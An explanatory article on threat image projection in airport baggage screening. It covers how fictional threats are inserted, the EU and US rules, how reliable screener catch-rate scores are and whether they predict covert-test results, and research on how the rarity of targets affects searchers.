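# Threat image projection and injected test targets: measuring how many errors human reviewers catch

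## What is threat image projection, and how does it work?

Threat image projection (TIP) is a software function of airport X-ray machines. It inserts images of fictional bombs, guns and knives into the real baggage images that a security screener is inspecting, and records whether the screener reports them. Airports, regulators and security companies use the records to judge how well individual screeners find prohibited items, and they hope the extra threats keep screeners alert. Each inserted image is a test item, a case with a known correct answer placed in a reviewer's normal work to see how the reviewer handles it. In principle, test items could be used in any job where a person checks a long run of mostly harmless cases, such as approving or rejecting military targets that a machine has proposed. But airports have used the method for more than twenty years, and most of what researchers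 know about it comes from them.

### The screener's task

At a cabin-baggage checkpoint, a screener sits beside the X-ray machine and decides from each bag's image whether the bag may go through or needs a search. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) describe one European airport where screeners rotate among four positions, usually about every 20 minutes, and log in with a personal ID each time they take over the screen.

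*Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) lists the main reasons X-ray images of bags are hard to read. Some threats look quite different in an X-ray image than in real life, and some look like harmless objects. An item is harder to recognise when it lies at an odd angle, other things cover it, or the bag is cluttered. People differ a good deal in how well they cope with these difficulties, and the differences persist among experienced screeners.

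Counting the real threats each screener catches and misses doesn't show who is good at the job, because real bombs and guns hardly ever turn up and nobody normally learns about the ones a screener lets through. American airports screened roughly 2 billion bags in fiscal year 2014, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Most screeners can expect to work for years without seeing a bomb. Rarity also makes people more likely to overlook what they are looking for, which is the second reason for inserting fake threats.

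Airports also use covert tests, in which people try to bring real prohibited objects past screeners unannounced. These tests are realistic but slow. The US patent *Threat image projection system*, on Google Patents, argues against relying on them because screeners soon recognise a tester who keeps coming back, so the airport needs many testers, and scoring each screener separately raises the cost further. At the airport they studied, Buser and colleagues could use just under 1,200 covert tests on 474 screeners over four years, about two and a half per person. Over the same period, the TIP system logged 1,199,838 insertions for 728 screeners, about 1,650 per person.

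### One test, step by step

The patent on Google Patents sets out the sequence as a flow chart, and the later descriptions agree with it in the main. A test in cabin baggage runs like this:

1. The software counts bags as they enter the machine and checks, for each one, whether an insertion is due. A supervisor sets the average ratio of insertions to bags and how irregularly they fall. The schedule follows the flow of bags and not the clock.
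2. If an insertion is due, the software picks an item from a library of stored threat images. The supervisor can fix the mix; the patent's example is 30% bombs, 20% guns, 10% knives, 10% hazardous materials and 30% complete bag images.
3. The software checks whether the item fits into the bag. A large weapon in a small purse would give the test away. If the item does not fit, the software cancels the insertion and tells the screener so, because part of the image may already have flashed up.
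4. Otherwise the software merges the item with the X-ray image of the passenger's bag, at a random position. The screener sees a single picture.
5. The screener presses the "threat" button or does not. The patent gives 6 seconds as an example of the time allowed. A press within that time counts as a hit, and silence counts as a miss.
6. A message on the screen tells the screener which it was.
7. The software stores the result under the screener's name.

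After a hit, the screener has to examine the same bag again with the inserted item removed, because the bag belongs to a real passenger and could still contain a real threat.

A screener may also raise an alarm when no test is running. After they press the button, the system displays a message that no image was inserted, and staff open the bag or swab it for traces of explosive. Until they press the button, screeners have no official way to tell whether a suspected threat is a test. The method's measurements depend on this, and an artefact, a visible flaw left by merging the images, can reveal the test.

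The library at Buser's airport held about 1,000 images for each of two types of X-ray machine. About 600 to 650 of them showed improvised explosive devices, and the rest showed guns, knives and other items. Each object appeared in four images taken from different angles, so a library of 1,000 images contained about 250 distinct objects. The airport said it replaced at least a tenth of the images every year.

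Most operators insert fictional threats into 1% to 4% of bags. Buser and colleagues report a target of 2.9% for their airport, and Hofer and Schwaninger worked with one insertion per 50 bags in cabin baggage and one per 30 in checked baggage. These rates are far higher than the real frequency of bombs. At 2.9%, a screener who looks at 200 bags in one session will see about six fictional threats.

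### Fictional threat items and combined threat images

The procedure above uses fictional threat items, which are X-ray images of a threat alone that the software merges with the image of the real bag in the machine. The alternative is a combined threat image, a stored picture of a whole bag with a threat already in it, which the software shows between the pictures of real bags.

The choice between them depends mostly on what the screener can see. At a passenger checkpoint, the screener sits next to the belt, can see the passengers and their luggage, and would notice a picture of a suitcase that nobody had put on the belt. Screeners of checked baggage often work in a separate room and see only images, so a stored picture of a whole bag can pass unnoticed.

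Combined images make scores fairer partly because their difficulty can be controlled. A fictional threat item appears at a random position in a random bag, so the same pistol may lie in the open for one screener and behind a laptop charger for the next. In a combined image, the threat stays in the same place in the same bag, and experts can check the images beforehand and remove any that are unrealistic, too easy or too hard. For the checked-baggage library that Hofer and Schwaninger used, police experts chose 64 improvised explosive devices, and X-ray specialists paired each with eight bags of graded difficulty.

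The library also contained each of those bags without the bomb. If the operator shows harmless stored bags as well as dangerous ones, the software can also count each screener's false alarms, because the correct answer is on record for both.

In cabin baggage, threat image projection (TIP) cannot measure the false alarm rate, so the usual score is the catch rate alone. If a screener presses the button when the software has inserted nothing, the log records a "non-TIP alarm", even if the screener has spotted a real knife. Hofer and Schwaninger add that the cabin systems they studied did not record correctly cleared bags either, so the number of harmless bags per screener had to be estimated from the average insertion ratio. They suggested that airports record real finds separately and subtract them from the non-TIP alarms.

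### Catch rate, false alarms and what lies behind them

The catch rate, which the literature usually calls the hit rate, is the share of threats that the screener reports. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless bags that the screener reports. Prevalence is the share of all bags that contain a threat. The invented counts below describe two screeners who each look at 1,030 bags, of which 30 contain a threat, a prevalence of 2.9%.

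| | Screener A | Screener B |
|---|---|---|
| Threats reported, out of 30 | 24 | 27 |
| Harmless bags reported, out of 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 90% |
| False alarm rate | 1% | 10% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 3.17 | 2.56 |
| Response criterion (c) | 0.74 | 0.00 |

B has the higher catch rate but also stops ten times as many innocent passengers. Part of B's higher rate comes from pressing the button more readily, and a screener who pressed it for every bag would catch 100% of threats.

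Signal detection theory, a standard tool of experimental psychology, separates the two things. It assumes that every bag gives the screener some feeling of suspicion, stronger on average for bags with a threat, and that the feelings form two overlapping bell curves, one for dangerous bags and one for harmless ones. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell the two kinds of case apart, that is, how far apart the curves lie. The usual measure is

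d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a standard bell curve, in standard deviations. For A this gives 0.84 − (−2.33) = 3.17, and for B 1.28 − (−1.28) = 2.56. So A is better at telling threats from harmless bags, in spite of the lower catch rate.

The response criterion is how much evidence the reviewer wants before reporting. One common measure is

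c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

which is zero when the reviewer's cut-off lies midway between the two curves and positive when the reviewer holds out for more evidence. A, at 0.74, is the more reluctant of the two. Two people with the same eyes and the same training can have quite different catch rates because their criteria differ, and one person's criterion can drift over a career or a shift.

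Real screeners differ in this way. Among the 333 cabin-baggage screeners in the study by Hofer and Schwaninger, the rate of non-TIP alarms ran from 0% to 19%. Some of those alarms will have been genuine finds, but false alarm rates also varied widely among the 74 checked-baggage screeners in the same paper, where the software could identify the harmless bags. Most cabin-baggage scores consist only of a catch rate, which Hofer and Schwaninger concluded is a doubtful measure of ability on its own.

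### From government trials to routine use

In the United States, the method grew out of the Aviation Security Improvement Act of 1990, in which Congress directed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to address the human side of airport security. The agency set up a programme that combined classroom-style computer training away from the checkpoint with TIP on the job. *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000* (Cormier and Fobes, 1996) describes how the FAA meant to test TIP on checked baggage at San Francisco, Atlanta and Manila, but contains no results.

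Cormier and Fobes expected two things to go wrong with a trained screener who never sees a bomb. First, the screener gets no fresh information about what threats look like and forgets the finer steps of examining a difficult image, so sensitivity falls. Second, nearly every alarm the screener raises turns out to be false, and the experience is often unpleasant, so the screener learns to raise fewer alarms and the criterion shifts. That pressure must be strong, because in a million bags with one real bomb, screener A's 1% false alarm rate produces about 10,000 alarms, of which at most one is right. Inserted threats were meant to fix both problems by showing screeners threats and rewarding them for reporting one.

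Under the trial plan, newly trained screeners would take a test away from the belt, work for eight hours without insertions, work for two weeks with them, and then take a second test. The FAA would then lower the insertion rate and follow the screeners for another two months to find out how few insertions would be enough. A pilot at San Francisco was to involve only three or four people, and Cormier and Fobes warned against generalising from so few screeners and sites.

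The scanner in these trials, the CTX 5000, also required test items to include more than an image. The machine examined each bag for explosives and either cleared it or raised an alarm. If it raised an alarm, a screener viewed the image, with the suspicious region outlined and figures for its density and mass alongside, and decided whether to clear the bag or declare it suspect. Each inserted image therefore needed an invented machine alarm and matching data. Because the screener's job was to overrule the machine when it was wrong, the software had to be able to insert false alarms as well as true ones.

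In 2005, Hofer and Schwaninger described TIP as a function of current X-ray machines, with a standard library based on an FAA set. *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, by the British contractor QinetiQ, says that the United Kingdom regulates TIP for cabin baggage and that the company has supported this for over 20 years. The method is still spreading to new equipment. The UK government publishes a list of approved libraries, the Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library software*. A log of later changes to the list, govdiff's *Threat image projection (TIP) library software* (2025), shows that officials adapted the list for checked-baggage libraries in April 2026 and added new approvals in July.

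### The rules in the European Union

The European rules are in point 12.5 of the annex to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015). The wording below is from the version kept in UK law, as of January 2023, so the EU's current text could differ in detail. The European Commission's February 2026 amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026), changed dozens of other points but not this one.

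Under point 12.5 a TIP system must be able to show fictional threat items or combined threat images, and operators must be able to set the percentage. Threats have to appear all over the bag, with no fixed position. Nothing may warn the screener that an insertion is coming or has just happened until the feedback message appears, and the system must present a message in four situations:

- the screener responded and there was an inserted image;
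- the screener did not respond and there was one;
- the screener responded and there was none;
- an insertion failed in a way the screener could see.

The message must not cover the bag, and it stays on the screen until the screener clears it. After a hit or a miss, the screener sees the inserted threat image along with the message.

When combined images are used, screeners must also be unable to see the bags going into the machine or work out that a stored image might be coming, and the library must be large enough that a screener would not normally see the same image twice within 12 months. Each screener works under a unique identifier, and the system must be able to keep individual results for at least 12 months. The national authority is responsible for checking that the images are realistic and the libraries are up to date.

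Point 12.5 does not set a pass mark. Buser and colleagues write that the EU prescribes additional training for screeners whose TIP scores fall below a threshold, and that some airports also reward or penalise staff according to their scores. An undated trade notice, Airport Suppliers' *Security Training & Consultancy*, gives the threshold as 75% of at least 80 images over four months. These figures deserve little weight without official confirmation, because they come from a vendor and the four-month period seems inconsistent with the six-month collection period that Buser and colleagues mention.

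### The rules in the United States

GAO described American practice as of September 2016, and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) may have changed it since. TSA policy then required the security director responsible for each airport to review TIP results every month. A screener who identified less than a target percentage of the images in a month had to take remedial training. TSA keeps the target secret. The consequence of missing the target was milder than that of failing a covert test, after which the law bars the screener from the duty tested until retraining is complete.

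TSA headquarters also used the results to maintain the image library. Staff might replace an image that nearly everyone caught with a harder one, and they re-examined images that screeners often missed, in case those were unrealistically difficult. This keeps the test at a difficulty that separates good screeners from poor ones, but it also means that the national catch rate can change with the images even if screeners are no better or worse at their work.

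The American system's data had large gaps. When airports installed new X-ray machines between 2009 and 2012, the TIP software did not work with some of them, and TSA left the function off for an extended period. Older machines could not send in their results automatically, and some airports never sent them by hand. In fiscal year 2013, nearly 14% of airports reported no TIP data. GAO judged the national figures too incomplete to describe trends, and TSA officials told the auditors that they had never systematically used those figures to plan training or change procedures.

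## How well does the score predict the catching of real threats?

An airport that retrains or rewards screeners based on their TIP scores assumes that the scores are reliable, meaning that measuring again would give much the same result, and valid, meaning that they reflect how well screeners catch real threats. A score can be reliable without being valid. For example, a screener who has learned to spot the pasted-in look of inserted images would score well every month but might still miss a real gun. An unreliable score can't be valid, though, because a score that is mostly luck can't predict how well a screener will catch real threats.

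Buser and colleagues knew of only one earlier study of how reliable TIP scores are, by Hofer and Schwaninger in 2005. The newer study is far larger, using the roughly 1.2 million insertions mentioned earlier, and covers July 2015 to June 2019.

### Separating skill from luck

Buser and colleagues start from classical test theory, a statistical model that psychologists first developed for questionnaires and tests. It treats every observed score as a true score plus an error:

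X = T + e

For a screener, T is the catch rate he or she would reach over an endless run of inserted images, and e is luck, such as an easy pistol one month and a bomb behind a laptop the next. The model assumes that luck averages out to zero and has nothing to do with ability. The variance of the scores across a group is then the variance in true ability plus the variance due to luck, and reliability is the part that comes from ability:

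reliability = variance of T / variance of X

At a reliability of 0.7, 70% of the variance between screeners' scores reflects real differences and 30% is due to chance. According to the textbooks that Buser and colleagues cite, 0.7 is enough for a first impression, or for comparing groups of screeners who are trying out different equipment. If a score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9.

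Nobody can observe T, so researchers estimate reliability indirectly. The split-half method makes two tests out of one. Buser and colleagues sorted each screener's insertions by date and paired neighbouring ones. They drew a number of pairs at random, then randomly assigned one insertion from each pair to group A and the other to group B. This gave each screener two catch rates, from different images seen over the same weeks. The two rates would be unrelated if scores were pure luck and would match if luck played no part, so their correlation across all screeners estimates the reliability of a test as long as one group. Because any single split could give an unusual result, the researchers repeated the procedure 10,000 times and averaged the results. They analysed each half-year separately because airports and authorities often total the scores over six months.

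### How many images a fair score needs

Luck evens out as a screener sees more images, so longer tests are more reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula, which dates from 1910, gives the size of the gain:

r₂ = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

Here r₁ is the reliability of the existing test, k is how many times longer the new test is, and r₂ is the reliability of the new one. Suppose that 100 images give a reliability of 0.7. For 50 images k is 0.5, and the formula gives 0.35 / 0.65, or about 0.54. To find the length needed for a given reliability, one can turn the formula round:

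k = r₂ × (1 − r₁) / (r₁ × (1 − r₂))

For a reliability of 0.9 this gives 0.27 / 0.07, or about 3.86, so the airport needs about 386 images per screener. For a reliability of 0.8 it needs about 171.

The formula assumes that every item measures the same ability and that this ability stays constant, and TIP might violate both assumptions. No two test pictures are alike, the airport replaces part of the library, and a screener may get better or worse within six months. Buser and colleagues therefore measured the reliability of tests of different lengths, from 5 to 50 images per group, and compared the results with the formula's predictions from 25 images. The measured and predicted reliabilities agreed closely in all eight half-years.

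They then calculated how many images each screener would have needed. The table shows three of the eight half-years and the average over all eight. The percentages in brackets are the shares of screeners who saw fewer images than they needed.

| Half-year | Reliability 0.7 | Reliability 0.8 | Reliability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2015 | 93 (16%) | 159 (25%) | 357 (52%) |
| January to June 2017 | 123 (18%) | 211 (27%) | 475 (66%) |
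| January to June 2019 | 189 (53%) | 324 (82%) | 728 (100%) |
| Average of all eight | 125 | 214 | 481 |

The figures for 0.9 are extrapolations, since the researchers had compared the formula with measured results only up to 50 images per group. Screeners at this airport saw an average of 345 insertions per half-year, which was usually enough for a reliability of 0.8 but not for 0.9. Jobs with fewer cases, which may well include target review, would need far longer to collect as many results.

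Buser and colleagues' headline figure of about 100 images is a minimum for rough sorting and too few for decisions about individuals. According to the trade notice from Airport Suppliers, the European threshold is based on 80 images, which would yield a reliability of about 0.6 at this airport's average.

Reliability shows how well a test separates good screeners from poor ones. The uncertainty in one person's score depends on the standard error:

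standard error = standard deviation of the scores × √(1 − reliability)

Suppose, as an invented example, that scores at an airport have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points and a reliability of 0.7. The standard error of a score is then about 4.4 points. A screener who scores 80% has a true catch rate between about 71% and 89%, with 95% confidence. If the pass mark were 75%, the airport couldn't be sure that the screener's true catch rate was above it.

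### Why the numbers grew

Between 2015 and 2019, the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 increased from 93 to 189. Catch rates had been rising, and after the fifth half-year they averaged at least 90%. When rates are that high, screeners' scores have little room to differ, which is called a ceiling effect.

Suppose that true catch rates at an airport run from 70% to 90%, so the best and worst screeners are 20 points apart, and that luck typically moves a score on a 100-image test by about 4 points. The airport then switches to an easier library, and true catch rates run from 93% to 97%. Luck now moves a score by only about 2 points, but the best and worst screeners are just 4 points apart, so luck is much more likely to put them in the wrong order. Buser and colleagues found the same pattern in their data, where measurement error shrank over the four years but the real differences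 between screeners shrank faster.

They could not tell why the scores went up. The screeners may have improved through training and experience, the airport may have selected better people, or the screeners may have become familiar with the images. Whatever the cause, they advise watching the average and, when the average gets close to 90%, replacing more of the images that nearly everybody catches.

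Hofer and Schwaninger had found the same problem with reliability. Among their 333 cabin-baggage screeners, the correlation between each screener's catch rates on odd and even days was 0.19 for one month of data and only 0.33 for seven months. Correlations between successive periods of one to three months ranged from 0.32 to 0.58. They concluded that the cabin-baggage data were not reliable enough to judge individuals. Among the 74 checked-baggage screeners, the odd–even correlation was 0.70 for one month and 0.94 for sixteen.

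Splitting the data halves the length of the test, and Hofer and Schwaninger did not correct for this. The Spearman–Brown formula raises their seven-month figure for cabin baggage to about 0.5, which is still poor, and the one-month figure for checked baggage to about 0.8.

They gave two explanations for the gap. First, nearly all the cabin baggage screeners scored close to the maximum, on a standard library they had already practised with for several weeks. Second, the checked-baggage system used combined threat images, while the cabin system placed its threats at random. The study can't separate these causes because the two systems differed in both ways. Buser and colleagues' findings suggest that random placement does not by itself prevent a good result, since their airport also used it and reached 0.7 with about 100 images while the library was hard enough.

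### Do high scorers catch more in covert tests?

Buser and colleagues checked whether the scores were valid by comparing them with the results of covert tests. The airport's auditors hid prohibited items in a bag or on the body. The researchers used only the nearly 1,200 tests, mentioned earlier, in which the item was in cabin baggage. Screeners found the item in 79% of these tests.

For each covert test, the researchers took the screener's catch rate on inserted images from six months before the test to six months after. They then estimated how the odds of finding the auditor's item (the chance of finding it divided by the chance of missing it) changed with that catch rate, controlling for the type of item, the checkpoint, the X-ray machine and the complexity of the test.

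Each additional standard deviation of TIP score multiplied a screener's odds of finding the item by about 1.5 (1.46 in the results table, 1.48 in the text). The standard error in the table gives a plausible range of about 1.25 to 1.7, so the link is unlikely to be chance.

The effect is moderate in percentage terms. An average screener who finds 79% of the items has odds of 0.79 / 0.21, or about 3.8. A screener who scores one standard deviation above average has odds 1.46 times as high, or about 5.5, and finds about 85%. One who scores one standard deviation below average has odds of 3.8 / 1.46, or about 2.6, and finds about 72%. If auditors tried to smuggle 100 items past each of these last two screeners, the higher scorer would find about 13 more than the lower scorer.

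How well the auditors hid the item mattered much more. In the most complex tests, the odds of finding it were about an eighth of those in the simplest. The airport's quality-control team reassessed each test's difficulty after learning the outcome, which may have exaggerated the difference. Even so, a good hiding place probably makes more difference than which of two ordinary screeners is at the machine.

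Two features of the study limit what an airport can conclude from it. The TIP scores included images that screeners saw after the covert test, so the study correlated two measures of each screener from roughly the same time and did not strictly test prediction. The scores were also based on an average of 1,072 images per screener. A score from 100 images depends more on chance and would predict covert test results less well, so the finding that TIP is valid doesn't fully apply to the shorter tests that the paper calls sufficient.

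### Ranking screeners and counting misses

The screeners caught a larger share of the inserted threats than of the auditors' items. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener with a TIP score of 90% to catch 90% of real threats, because real threats are harder to find on average. They say this is because some of the inserted images are unrealistic and too easy.

TIP scores can help show which of two screeners detects more threats, but no fixed amount can be subtracted from a score to correct it, because the gap depends on how hard the image library is, and the library changes. The 79% is no better as an estimate of the share of real threats caught, since it depends on how difficult the airport made its covert tests. Real smugglers choose their own items and hiding places, and too few of them turn up for anyone to work out the true rate.

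Buser and colleagues also recommend TIP scores for comparing performance over time, but the unexplained rise in scores at their own airport is a reason for caution. Comparing screeners who work with the same library in the same months is safer, though regular screeners may still score higher than newcomers if they know the images better.

American data are more mixed. In *Predicting Airport Screening Officers' Visual Search Competency With a Rapid Assessment*, Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe (2018) examined whether a short tablet test could predict how well screeners do their job. TSA screeners looked for prohibited items in 72 simulated X-ray images, and those who did better were also faster and more accurate at the checkpoint. The researchers also examined other measures, including TIP and covert-test results. According to Buser and colleagues, those two correlated at 0.31 in one analysis and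 not at all in a second data set, and Mitroff and colleagues concluded that the validity of TIP scores remained unclear. On a 2017 conference poster of nearly the same title, Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe (2017) declared that two of the three own a company that predicts and assesses aviation security performance.

A missing correlation between TIP scores and covert test results is weaker evidence against TIP than it seems, because each screener faces so few covert tests. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the average was about two and a half. If chance affects one covert test as much as one inserted image, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a score based on two and a half tests a reliability of about 0.05. On average, the correlation between two scores can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities, so the limit here would be about 0.2 even if TIP measured exactly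 the right ability. Buser and colleagues avoided this problem by modelling each covert test separately, which requires many tests. Their study is the better evidence, but it covers a single airport and its data are confidential.

### What a catch rate alone can't show

At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the TIP system recorded only the total number of ordinary bags that screeners rejected. Many of those rejections weren't false alarms, since screeners also stop bags for oversized liquids or for laptops that passengers forgot to take out. The researchers therefore had no false alarm rate, so they could not calculate sensitivity or the response criterion.

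This does not explain why high scorers did better in the covert tests. They may have been better at reading X-ray images, or they may have been more willing to flag a bag, which helps catch both inserted threats and auditors' test items. The difference may not matter to an airport that only wants to know who stops more threats. But an airport that sends low scorers to image training may be training people who already read images well enough and are just reluctant to hold up the queue.

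Hofer and Schwaninger give an example of the second possibility in *Reliable and Valid Measures of Threat Detection Performance in X-ray Screening*. They write that on the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, many screeners began to reject bags at the slightest doubt. The catch rate and the false alarms both went up, while the ability to tell dangerous bags from harmless ones stayed about the same. They give no figures, but one would expect this pattern from people whose criterion had moved.

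The same paper gives some idea of how much the missing false alarm rate matters in practice. It reports on 62 people who took computer tests before and after training to recognise bombs in X-ray images. Half the bags contained no bomb, so the false alarm rate could be measured too. The catch rate correlated with d′ at between 0.74 and 0.78, so the catch rate alone put people in roughly the right order but misplaced a good many of them.

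Recording false alarms doesn't settle everything either. The calculation of d′ assumes that suspicion follows bell curves of equal width. Hofer and Schwaninger checked this by asking participants how confident they were in each answer and plotting the catch rate against the false alarm rate at each level of confidence. The points fitted two straight lines better than the smooth curve that the theory predicts. They therefore recommended reporting another measure, A′, next to d′. With H for the catch rate and F for the false alarm rate, its formula is

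A′ = 0.5 + (H − F) × (1 + H − F) / (4 × H × (1 − F))

How screeners A and B, the invented pair introduced earlier, compare depends on the measure. On d′, the more cautious A is clearly better, with 3.17 to B's 2.56. On A′, they are practically equal, at 0.946 and 0.944. An airport would have to decide which model of suspicion it believed before ranking them.

### When the covert tests go wrong

Checking TIP scores against covert tests works only if those tests are reliable, and the American ones had serious problems. TSA ran about 6,500 covert tests a year nationwide, using local role players. In fiscal year 2015 it hired a contractor to run the same tests independently at 40 airports. GAO reports that screeners did worse in the contractor's tests than in the earlier local ones, so the earlier pass rates were probably too high.

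TSA was still looking for the causes when GAO published its audit. The initial results fitted officials' existing suspicion that some airports could not keep their tests secret. Officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted said it was hard to find role players screeners wouldn't recognise. One smaller airport used new hires, members of the National Guard and staff from other federal agencies. The gap between the two sets of results narrowed over six more months of contractor testing, and TSA attributed this to better communication with the airports.

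A leak like this would raise the covert catch rate in a study such as Buser and colleagues', because screeners who recognise the tester need not read the image. It would also weaken the link with TIP scores, because recognising a face is a different skill from finding a knife in a cluttered bag. The airport in their study recruited its auditors for the purpose, and nothing in the paper suggests that screeners knew them, but the researchers didn't check whether they did.

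GAO could not publicly compare American TIP results with covert test results, because the covert results were classified and the TIP data had the gaps described earlier, which were widest at small airports. By fiscal year 2014, all airports in TSA's two highest risk categories were submitting TIP data, while the share submitting none had generally grown in the two lowest categories. Other airports may have submitted only some of their results, and TSA officials said it would be difficult to determine how much was missing.

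In the same period, ABC News reported a much worse result. Undercover testers had got mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015, *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*). The sources were officials who knew the results of an investigation by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department. Government officials later confirmed the figure to CNN, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *TSA screeners failed to detect banned explosives, weapons at multiple airports*.

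The tests' catch rate of 4% applies to the whole checkpoint, not just to people looking at X-ray images. In one attempt, the tester set off a metal detector, and the officer who then patted him down missed a fake bomb taped to his back. The inspector general, John Roth, told a committee of Congress that November that the tests were meant to try out the checkpoint as a whole, and that the failures lay in technology and procedures as well as in human error (Roth, 2015, *TSA*). He said the tests took place at eight airports, while ABC had reported dozens. Roth (2016), in *Examining Management Practices and Misconduct at TSA*, said the tests covered the performance of checkpoint screeners and of automated target recognition software, which marks suspicious spots on body scans. The full results are classified, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 67 failures involved an X-ray image.

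The testers' skill doesn't explain the result. Roth told the committee that his testers were auditors with no special knowledge or training. In 2013 John Pistole, then head of the TSA, had played down earlier failures by calling the undercover testers "super terrorists" who knew exactly which weaknesses to exploit. A further round of tests by the inspector general's office had a failure rate of around 80%, according to an ABC News source quoted in International Airport Review's *'Disturbing' TSA failures laid bare in undercover test*. TIP covers only one step of the screening process, so a checkpoint can have excellent TIP scores and still let most testers through if the other steps fail.

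GAO had recommended that TSA collect complete TIP results, analyse them nationally and check whether airports acted on the lessons of covert tests. GAO has since closed all three recommendations as implemented. For the first, it accepted as evidence new procedures and monthly reports that list the airports with missing data. In the one region for which TSA supplied details, four airports had sent nothing for October 2016. Staff recovered the data from three of them, and the fourth had too few passengers to produce any.

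In July 2017, after analyzing the national TIP results, TSA reported that they were of little use for designing training because the software puts threat images into bags at random. The agency said it would instead rely on intelligence, covert tests and special image-reading sessions. TSA called TIP an effective way to keep screeners vigilant, but GAO's account of the decision contains no evidence for that claim.

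## Do inserted threats keep reviewers alert and improve what they catch?

TSA's belief that TIP keeps screeners vigilant is common in the trade. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2018), the newsletter of a Swiss company that sells TIP libraries and software, says TIP raises motivation and attention because screeners see threats more often and get immediate feedback. The newsletter contains no comparison with screeners who work without TIP. Good evidence that TIP scores are accurate wouldn't show that TIP improves performance either, since a test can rank screeners correctly without making any of them better.

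### Three ways an inserted threat could help

People miss rare things more often, and inserting threats makes them less rare. The message after each insertion gives screeners feedback, which can teach them what threats look like and show them their mistakes. Screeners who know that any bag may be a test, and that the result is recorded, may also look harder at every bag.

An airport could find out which of these matters by dividing its screeners at random into four groups:

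| Group | Knows that tests may occur | Sees inserted threats | Gets feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | No | No | No |
| Warning only | Yes | No | No |
| Silent insertions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Full TIP | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each row adds one component to the row above, so the difference between neighbouring rows would show what that component contributes. In the "silent" group, the system can leave misses unmentioned, but after a hit it has to tell the screener that the threat was fictional, or staff will search the bag for it.

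The airport would have to compare the groups on covert tests, because the first two groups would have no TIP score. It would also have to count false alarms to separate sensitivity from the response criterion.

### Rare targets and cautious searchers

In 2005 the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked untrained people to search artificial baggage images. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite studies that found the same effect in radiologists and American airport screeners. The airport study was a 2013 experiment by Wolfe's group with newly trained staff.

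When targets are rare, searchers want more evidence before they call something a target, and they give up sooner on an image where they have found nothing. Eye-tracking studies are consistent with this. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that searchers look directly at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, July 2026), the largest synthesis so far, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which 1% to 30% of images contained a target with one in which 40% to 60% did. When targets were rare, participants were more cautious about reporting them, with a shift in response criterion of about 1.8 standard deviations. Their sensitivity hardly differed (0.13 standard deviations, which could easily be chance). Professionals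 and novices shifted their criterion by similar amounts. The 1.8 figure is probably too high, because the smaller studies reported larger shifts, a common sign that weak results went unpublished.

When the FAA planned its trials in the 1990s, Cormier and Fobes expected screeners who never see a bomb to lose sensitivity and become less willing to raise an alarm. The pooled evidence mainly supports the drop in willingness, so TIP may work mostly by making screeners readier to raise an alarm.

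That also produces more false alarms. In an invented example, a screener has a sensitivity (d′) of 2.5 and a criterion (c) of 1.0, which gives a catch rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 1.2% under the formulas given earlier. If inserted threats lower the criterion to 0.7 and change nothing else, the screener catches 71% of threats and stops 2.6% of harmless bags. Over a million bags, that means about 13,400 extra searches. If one of those bags held a real bomb, the airport would make roughly 120,000 extra searches for each additional bomb it caught. An airport might well accept that, since a bag search takes a few minutes, but the screener would be no better at reading X-ray images than before.

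Studies disagree about whether sensitivity changes with how often threats appear, partly because of how researchers calculate it. Buser's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, describes an experiment in which 71 professional screeners inspected simulated bags, once with threats in 12.5% of them and once with threats in half. Their d′ was higher when threats were rare, although they also worked faster. Buser considers it implausible that screeners get both better and faster at finding rare threats. She attributes the result to the assumption that the two bell curves of suspicion, for harmless and dangerous bags, are equally wide, which Hofer and Schwaninger had also found reason to doubt. In her data, the curve for harmless bags was only about two-thirds as wide as the curve for dangerous ones. She recommends d_a,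 a variant of d′ that allows for unequal widths.

### How much rarity can TIP remove?

Most of the rare-target conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed had target rates between 2% and 5%. At its usual insertion rates, TIP therefore raises the threat rate screeners see from almost zero to about the level psychologists use to produce the rarity effect.

A rough calculation suggests that more frequent threats might do little on their own. In the pooled data, each percentage point of difference in prevalence went with an extra criterion shift of about 0.054 standard deviations. At that rate, the 2.9 points that one European airport aimed for would shift the criterion by about 0.16, less than a tenth of the total effect. This is a long extrapolation, because the experiments compared conditions 25 to 48 points apart and few tested prevalence below 1%, the range for real bombs. The first few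 threats may also count for much more than later ones. But if the estimate is even approximately right, any large benefit from TIP would have to come mostly from feedback or the sense of being watched.

Finding common prohibited items, such as water bottles, probably doesn't help screeners much in catching rare threats. Chen and Howe report an experiment in which a water bottle on 44% of images did not reduce misses of a gun that appeared on 1%. Frequent targets helped only when they belonged to the same category as the rare one, as when searchers looked for "any tool" and one kind of tool appeared often.

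### Feedback can push either way

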